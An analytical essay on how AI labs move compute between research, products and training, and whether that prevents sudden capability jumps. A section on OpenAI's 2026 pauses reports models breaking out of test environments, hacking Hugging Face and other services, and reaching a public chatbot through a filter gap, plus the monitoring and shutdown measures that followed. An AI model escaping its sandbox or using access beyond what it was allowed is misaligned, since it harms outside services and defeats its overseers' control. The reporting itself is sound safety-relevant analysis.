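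OpenAI probably used the compute it saved on the final run for experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025 (its later estimate for 2025 is about $8 billion), so spending rose even though the flagship model had become cheaper to train. OpenAI gave up, at least for a while, a model that combined GPT-4.5's size with extensive reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve, but doubts that this mattered much, since the company could instead have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

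In this case OpenAI was short of time, problems to train on and compute for experiments. A shortage of chips for the final run doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since OpenAI had already found enough for GPT-4.5. Moving chips from experiments to the final run would have left even less compute for experiments. The discoverer of a new method could be in the same position, with managers willing to provide a large cluster before anyone knows how to use the method on it.

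OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so this account is an outside reconstruction. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because it thought OpenAI would by then have learned to do reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

### The surge in demand in spring 2025

Sudden demand from customers can take compute away from research. In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it so heavily that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote within days that the company's GPUs were "melting". OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make. Altman later told Bloomberg that the company had also borrowed compute from research and slowed some features because it didn't have hundreds of thousands of idle GPUs.

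xAI and Google reportedly shifted capacity to inference that spring as well. It is unclear how many chips any of the three companies moved, for how long, or which research had to wait.

OpenAI must have moved quickly, since the surge began almost as soon as the feature came out. Research chips can serve customers without the network that a large training run needs, so a lab could probably move them just as fast to a method that gets better answers through more inference. Lending the chips was presumably also easier than reassigning them permanently, since a research team is more likely to give up its chips for a few weeks than for good.

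### OpenAI drops its video model

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, its video-generation app, which had reached the top of the iPhone's App Store after launching in September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app was using significant compute when all the frontier companies were short of it for both research and customers. OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products that use a lot of compute, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*.

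OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora too. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes the closure as part of a turn toward business customers ahead of a possible stock market listing, and counts Sora among OpenAI's unprofitable products. Copyright holders had also complained about the use of their work. A shortage of compute makes a product like Sora harder to justify keeping, but OpenAI might have dropped it anyway.

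OpenAI planned to close Sora in stages over the six months after announcing the decision. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the last day for the app and website, and September 24 for the API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. Some chips probably became free sooner as users left.

Field (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that OpenAI dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT along with the Sora app, and that it would wind down a $1 billion deal with Disney. But a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* said the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world to advance robotics. That research also needs compute, so the closure can't have freed everything the Sora project was using.

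The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted to move the resources to more profitable investments, but it is unclear how many chips that involved or which projects got them. A researcher who needed compute that April could not have counted on the chips behind the API. But closing a product frees its chips permanently, so they could support a method that will need compute for years.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

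OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice within three months in 2026. Stopping was quick, but getting the chips back to useful work took much longer.

#### July and August

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

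Restarting was slow because engineers had to check each kind of job separately. They restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly soon. Some jobs then resumed under the new controls, but others needed changes first. By mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model, were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

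#### September

On September 20 an AI agent that was practicing information searches found a gap in the network filters around its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the alert reached human reviewers within another three. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any inference in which the models used tools. ChatGPT and the customer API kept running.

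Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 11 days after the incident and six days after the announcement. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

By November, OpenAI could halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese article on its safety measures. But to use the chips for something else, the lab also needs another job that is ready and allowed to run on them.

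#### What the chips did meanwhile

There seems to be no public account of how OpenAI used the chips from the paused runs, though some of its other work gives clues. In August it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, which must have used some inference compute. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety, which could mean staff as well as chips.

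The new monitoring needs compute permanently, and OpenAI estimated the amount at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If 50,000 chips are running models that need monitoring, about 10,000 more are needed to monitor them. OpenAI redirected compute to this new system within weeks, although the system was for safety and did not improve capability.

The chips from paused runs may have been hard to reuse, because many replacement jobs, such as experiments in which a frontier model ran code, would have fallen under the same restrictions. Pretraining was probably easier to continue, since a model that is only learning to predict text doesn't use tools.

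On September 11, between the two pauses, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. Since the largest reinforcement learning run had been on hold only weeks earlier, the shortage might mean that OpenAI couldn't easily switch training chips to serving customers. But the run may have restarted by then, or other research may have taken its chips.

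OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If the September pause left a tenth of its fleet idle, OpenAI wasted about $80 million between the announcement and the restart, or $150 million if training had stopped on the day of the incident. The delay may have mattered more. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' calls for slower development, OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of a new generation of models by six weeks, though not because of an accident. It is also unclear how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks.

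A pause could help someone with a new method. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment training rather than restart the one in which the September incident happened. Once a lab has given up a run, even a modest improvement is worth adopting, because the lab has no nearly finished work to lose. But the method has to be ready. A team that needed two weeks to adapt its code would have missed the September pause.

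### How the cases compare

| Case | Reason for the move | Where the compute came from | How long it took | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, from 2024 | New method | Probably the experiment budget at first | About four months from o1 to o3, with a tenfold increase | Little at first, later some of the growth in pretraining |
| GPT-5, 2025 | New method | A smaller pretraining run | Six months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | A larger model with extensive reinforcement learning |
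| Image generator, 2025 | Sudden demand | Research and other features | Probably days | Some research time |
| Sora, 2026 | Change of priorities | A product | One month for the app, six for the API | The app, video in ChatGPT and the Disney deal |
| Pause announced in August 2026 | Safety | Reinforcement learning and jobs using tools | Immediate stop, at least two weeks to restart | Progress on frontier research |
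| Pause in September 2026 | Safety | Training and evaluation of the latest models | 11 days from the incident to the restart | One training run, and time against competitors |

Of these cases, only the reasoning models and GPT-5 involved a new method, and it was essentially the same one. We can therefore generalize from only one discovery, which was unusually convenient because it gave large gains before it needed many chips. A method that shows its value only in a very large run would have been much harder to get started, and none of these cases shows how a lab would treat it.

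Failed attempts to move compute, and refused requests for it, rarely become public. The disputes over compute at Google and on OpenAI's Superalignment team became known around the time well-known researchers left. If a lab turns down a request to test a method on 5,000 chips, outsiders will probably never hear of it, and the lab may never learn whether the method would have worked. The known cases therefore probably make moving compute look easier than it usually is.

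## Whether committed compute prevents a sudden jump

Since moving compute takes time and has a cost, one might conclude that a new method can't suddenly make AI much more capable. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but several writers come close to parts of it. A reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A major new method pays off only with frontier-scale compute.
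2. That compute is already doing valuable work.
3. Moving it takes time and gives up progress elsewhere.
4. Meanwhile, older methods improve and rivals advance.
5. Therefore the gain from the new method arrives gradually.

To test the argument, suppose a jump is "sudden" if a lab's best model gains two years of ordinary progress in methods within three months. If better methods normally triple effective compute each year, that is a ninefold gain.

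### The nearest published arguments

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, because many people will be trying. A model can go from useless to impressive within days of training, but Christiano thinks this hardly matters compared with how much better the finished model is than the best one the same developer could have trained six months earlier. This argument relies on competition, so it would hold even if some chips were idle.

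Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow smoothly. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since AI might speed up research.

A lab whose compute is fully committed can still triple the compute in one run by taking chips from experiments. The inputs to a single project can therefore jump while the lab's total stays the same. The lab can't triple its whole fleet overnight, which is one reason to expect its total compute to change smoothly.

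### Which methods need large compute

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, divides innovations into two classes. Compute-independent innovations help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and tested several innovations on a small language model (165 million parameters).

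| Innovation | Class | Compute multiplier in training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention, combined | Independent | about 3.5 in the small model |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1, or no gain |
| The transformer, the basic design of today's language models | Dependent | 10 to 50 at large scale |

Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. When the method appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. It became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to limit them.

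Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of past gains. If so, premise 1 is right about the discoveries that matter most. But nearly all the compute-dependent innovations the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so that estimate depends heavily on one discovery. The team also ran its own tests at only one scale and did not cover data or anything after pretraining.

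Even a compute-dependent method may need only a small part of a lab's fleet. Josephson's main recent example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose most important innovations worked best at scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.8 million used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. About 2,000 chips could do that run in two months, which is a lot of compute for a university but roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

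#### Finding a method before using it at scale

A lab can also discover that a method improves with scale without training a full-sized model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method has a multiplier of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If the multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the lab would see it rise to about 1.4 at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.8 at 10²².

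| Size of the test | Share of the full run | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 0.01% | 1.4 |
| 10²² | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 1% | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 10% | 3.1 |
| 10²⁵ | 100% | 4.0 |

The first result could easily be noise. By the fourth, the lab has a clear trend and has used little more than 1% of the full run's compute. The lab could then reasonably bet on a multiplier of about 4, though real trends are less regular and some do not continue.

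Davidson had made a similar point in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments close to frontier size than it could ten years ago. Progress didn't slow, as it should have if it depended on such experiments. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown. Labs now test ideas on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would once have been a lot of compute and is probably enough to identify many compute-dependent methods. Both accounts suggest that researchers at a frontier lab could identify a good method with a modest share of its chips.

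The final run may not need a large share either. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic released in December, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less. These include models that advanced the frontier. At an MFU of 25%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 52,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 4% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025, and its fleet has grown since.

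Premise 1 is therefore true of many methods, but "frontier-scale compute" now seems to mean a few percent of a leading lab's chips. Most of the compute a lab uses to stay at the frontier goes to work other than the training run itself. In the same report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

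#### A method that needs very little

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, rejects premise 1 more completely. His *Foom & Doom* (2025) predicts that today's language models will give way to a different kind of AI, built on a fairly simple learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. Byrnes expects this kind of AI to need surprisingly little compute, and thinks that going from the first impressive system to one far beyond human ability might take no more than about 30 person-years of research.

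If Byrnes is right that a new method would need little compute, committed compute offers almost no protection against a sudden jump. A small team could rent the chips it needs, and a frontier lab could find them within one project's quota. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power, though not that anyone is close to finding its algorithm. Language models needed scale for their largest gains, but this is weak evidence against Byrnes's prediction, which concerns a different kind of system. The argument from committed compute can't answer that prediction, because it assumes that a new method would need a lot of compute.

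### Whether a large gain repays the move

The larger the gain, the less premises 2 and 3 matter. The lab in the earlier example has 1,000 units of compute and uses 100 for its main run, 400 for experiments and 500 for customers. Suppose a very valuable capability, such as doing most of the lab's own research, requires 30 times the effective compute of the current main run. If the new method multiplies effective compute by *m*, the lab needs a run of 3,000/*m* units to reach that capability.

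| Multiplier | Units the run needs | What the lab must give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | impossible without more chips or a longer run |
| 3 | 1,000 | all experiments and all service to customers |
| 5 | 600 | all experiments and a fifth of service |
| 10 | 300 | half of the experiments |
| 30 | 100 | nothing outside the main run |

A discovery that makes compute 30 times as effective needs fewer chips to reach a given goal than one that makes it 3 times as effective. A lab whose chips are all in use therefore faces a serious obstacle to using the smaller discovery, but almost none to using the larger one.

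A large gain can also justify a very disruptive move. If a lab's methods improve threefold a year and it stops all other experiments for three months, it loses about a 1.3-fold improvement. A tenfold gain is worth far more than that, while a 1.2-fold gain isn't worth an interruption and can wait for the next planned run. Losing customers could do more damage, especially to a company with large bills to pay, but the table suggests that a lab with a multiplier of 10 could take the chips from research rather than from serving customers.

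This objection holds only if there is a threshold worth reaching. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same value, a better method gives the lab no reason to move extra chips into the run, as the comparison of busy and idle hardware showed. Managers would take such a drastic step if they believed a particular capability was within reach and a competitor might get there first.

#### Large gains that look small

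Managers can't respond to the size of a gain until they know it. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that labs frequently find improvements with multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10.

Suppose that 100 new methods each seem to have a multiplier of 3 in small tests. At full scale, 80 of them turn out to have a multiplier of 1.2, 18 a multiplier of 2, and only two a multiplier of 10. The average is about 1.5, so a manager who stopped half the lab's experiments for each promising result would nearly always regret it. The two great discoveries have to wait for larger tests along with the other 98. (These proportions are invented, and labs don't publish the real ones.)

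Methods like multi-query attention have a worse problem, because their early results give nobody a reason to pay for the next test. They may get little attention for years. This supports the argument for gradual progress, since even a very good method can't cause a sudden jump while labs ignore it.

But a long period of neglect can also make the eventual change more abrupt. While a method looks worse than its rivals, few people work on it and few chips run it. When it finally overtakes them, a lab can move many researchers and chips to it at once, and the easiest improvements have yet to be found. The delay in recognizing a good method may therefore concentrate progress in a short period instead of spreading it out.

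### Cheaper models and more copies

A method that reduces the compute needed to run a model doesn't require redirecting chips, because the chips already serving the model can run more copies of it.

A more efficient method can free up compute even when every chip is busy. Suppose a lab serves a model on 500,000 chips, running 500 copies that use 1,000 chips each. If a new method cuts the compute per copy tenfold, the same chips can run 5,000 copies. If customers still use 500, they need only 50,000 chips, and the lab can use the other 450,000 to run 4,500 copies for its own research.

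A lab can switch quickly to better serving software, because engineers can install it on one group of chips at a time and each group benefits immediately. Methods that change the model itself usually take longer. Multi-query attention, for example, saves no compute in training but lets each chip serve more users, and a lab has to build it into its next model or retrain its current one.

Customers may use up the saving, as they mostly did at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 its revenue ran at about seven times the 2025 rate, while its spending on inference less than doubled. A lab that wanted the extra copies for itself could keep its prices and usage limits unchanged, giving up potential revenue without reducing anyone's service.

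#### Yudkowsky and Soares on hardware overhang

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer a related argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. Some people had argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible so that the smartest systems would always need a large share of the world's hardware, which would keep any single breakthrough from suddenly producing thousands of powerful AIs. OpenAI's Sam Altman used a version of this argument in 2023, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that he then rushed to build far more hardware.

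They think intelligence probably has threshold effects. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but its consequences came very quickly for other species. An AI that occupied much of the world's compute might be smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They believe there is plenty of room for such improvements because a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb. A one-gigawatt site draws roughly as much power as ten million human bodies at 100 watts each.

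Their other reply is that, as noted earlier, a finished training run frees enough chips to run many copies of the model. A jump of this kind requires no new method. To prevent it, a lab would have to give those chips to something else immediately.

Yudkowsky and Soares show that full use of compute today doesn't guarantee gradual progress, since an efficient algorithm could turn hardware that is already in use into an overhang. They haven't shown that an AI could find such an algorithm quickly. That depends on how much compute the search needs, and copies of the AI would need the same chips as its experiments.

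#### What extra copies could do

Forethought uses a standard economic formula to examine this competition. Let *L* be research labor, including AI copies, and *K* the compute for experiments, each set to 1 at its present level. With equal weights on the two, the pace of software progress is

*Y* = (0.5*K*^*ρ* + 0.5*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, compute is a bottleneck, because as *L* grows without limit, the *L* term falls to zero and *Y* can't rise above 0.5^(1/*ρ*). At *ρ* = 0, the formula becomes √(*KL*), which has no ceiling and is close to Tadepalli's model.

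| *ρ* | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4, one estimate for US manufacturing | 2.4 | 3.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |

A tenfold increase in copies thus makes research only about two to three times as fast, whichever value is right. Progress would speed up, but without an immediate jump. The estimates differ much more at 100 times the labor, and nobody has tested the formula that far outside the range of ordinary economic data.

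Forethought expects the true value to lie between −0.2 and 0. Copies could be smarter, faster and more numerous than present researchers, and better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

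Davidson updated this view in *Updates from METR report* (2026), after METR's report on Anthropic. Extra labor had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without hitting a compute bottleneck, which counts against the most pessimistic values of *ρ*. But Davidson had always thought a later bottleneck more plausible. Tadepalli would also object that Anthropic's research compute grew at the same time, so the company didn't really test what labor could do alone.

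### Whether others catch up in the meantime

Older methods improve while a lab tests a new one and finds chips for it. Suppose the older methods improve threefold a year, the tests and decisions take two months, and the training run takes three months. The next table shows how far ahead of the ordinary trend the lab would still be when the run ended.

| Multiplier | Equivalent ordinary progress | Lead after five months |
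|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3 months | none |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 45 months |

Premise 4 therefore holds for small gains but not for very large ones. The result also depends on how fast the field's methods improve. If they improved 27-fold a year, a multiplier of 3 would be worth only four months of progress, so the lab would have no lead after five months. A multiplier of 10 would still leave it about three months ahead at that point.

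The table probably understates the lead, since it assumes that ordinary improvements help only the old method. Better training data, for instance, would usually help both.

More importantly, a delay doesn't make a gain gradual. With a multiplier of 10, the lab finishes no new model for five months, then finishes one that meets the definition of a sudden jump. The model is better than the old method would have produced with the same compute at the start, by the equivalent of 25 months of ordinary progress. Outsiders may have had no warning, because the company ran the tests internally. The gain would be gradual only if the lab also used or released weaker versions along the way.

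Committed compute might well prevent a sudden jump, because managers tend to hand out chips in stages and each stage can produce a useful model. OpenAI's expansion of reinforcement learning, for example, produced o1 and then o3. A lab with a million idle chips could have gone straight to o3 if it had enough training problems. Committed compute therefore makes a gradual release more likely, but doesn't guarantee one.

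According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, reasoning models appear to have brought a one-time jump in capabilities during that period, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as before. One of the paper's four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Those tasks allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

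OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The industry looked as if it had accelerated twice because a different company was leading each time. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later.

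If so, a method that was public in outline still gave one company a faster trend for about a year. A shortage of chips might explain the gap, but skill, training problems or priorities could explain it equally well. If METR's explanation for Anthropic's later acceleration is right, and AI was doing more of the research, the comparison is much less relevant.

### The 2026 pretraining data

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that allow a more direct look at a recent acceleration. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety limits.

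Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure, which is also called log-perplexity. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "chocolate". The evaluators take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, and average this over a whole text:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

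A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct tokens a typical (geometric mean) probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%. OpenAI tested its models on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The next table adds figures from 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

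| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI's unreleased November model | 0.732 | no score |

#### A step or a steeper slope

In METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

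The fall in OpenAI's loss looks more like a steeper slope than a single step. After a single step, later models would have stayed near the new level, but the loss kept falling. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate. But each base model comes from a separate training run, so any slope on this chart is a series of steps. With only a few models since February, a steady acceleration would look much the same as two or three large improvements.

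gw's explanation, that OpenAI had finally fixed its problems with larger pretraining runs, favors a few large improvements. The evidence includes a comment by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw puts the gap between that model and the base of GPT-6.2 Astra at five to six months. That left the company time for another large run, or for several that overlapped.

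This account is plausible, and it weakens the case for gradual progress, because the delay bunched two years of gains together. Committed compute may have caused part of the delay, since reinforcement learning was competing with pretraining for chips. But gw blames the delay on failed attempts at scaling, which more chips alone might not have fixed.

Anthropic's figures show a more modest change. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Three unreleased models then reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Loss therefore fell at a rate of 0.043 a year from April to November, about twice the earlier rate.

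Some of this doubling may only reflect how the chart dates models. It plots a released model at its release date, perhaps months after training, but an unreleased model sooner after training. Connecting the two kinds of point makes the recent slope look steeper. Anthropic's losses also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the companies evaluate on different text and tokenize it differently.

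OpenAI's own curve may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the company didn't correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could distort the early part of the curve, but it wouldn't easily explain the sharp fall in 2026. Toby Ord suggests that the curve's whole shape might be a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

#### Capability can jump when loss does not

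Capability scores don't follow loss closely, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 described earlier shows. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss began to fall about four to ten times faster in 2026, while the capability index didn't accelerate similarly.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss figures miss. Among openly available reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability improved 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of openly available reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35–75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a lab could gain about half the usual progress without pretraining a better base model.

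A steady fall in loss could also produce sudden capabilities. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the rate since February, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in about two and a half to four months, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If that remains true, the next model's capabilities may surprise even a lab that sees its loss falling smoothly.

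#### What the figures can't show

OpenAI's chart doesn't show the compute behind each model, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Suppose the old method would need 100 times the previous model's compute to match a new model. The lab might have used ten times as much compute and a method with a multiplier of 10, or the same compute and a method with a multiplier of 100. The new model would appear at the same point on the chart either way, though only the first route requires the lab to find many more chips.

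McCandlish's figure is more informative about allocation. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, better methods must explain much of its recent progress, and those runs didn't occupy its whole fleet. The figure doesn't show how many chips the company needed for the experiments that found those methods, or whose work those experiments displaced. OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent figure.

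Davidson suggests a measurement that would help separate the two. A lab would train a model with its 2026 methods on the amount of compute it used in 2025, and work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In Davidson's invented example, a lab triples its compute and estimates an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold from the full-sized 2026 model. The smaller model gives 2.5-fold, so most of the gain would have been available without a larger run. If OpenAI published that comparison for the months around February 2026, along with each run's chip count and start date, outsiders could check whether its progress had to wait for compute.
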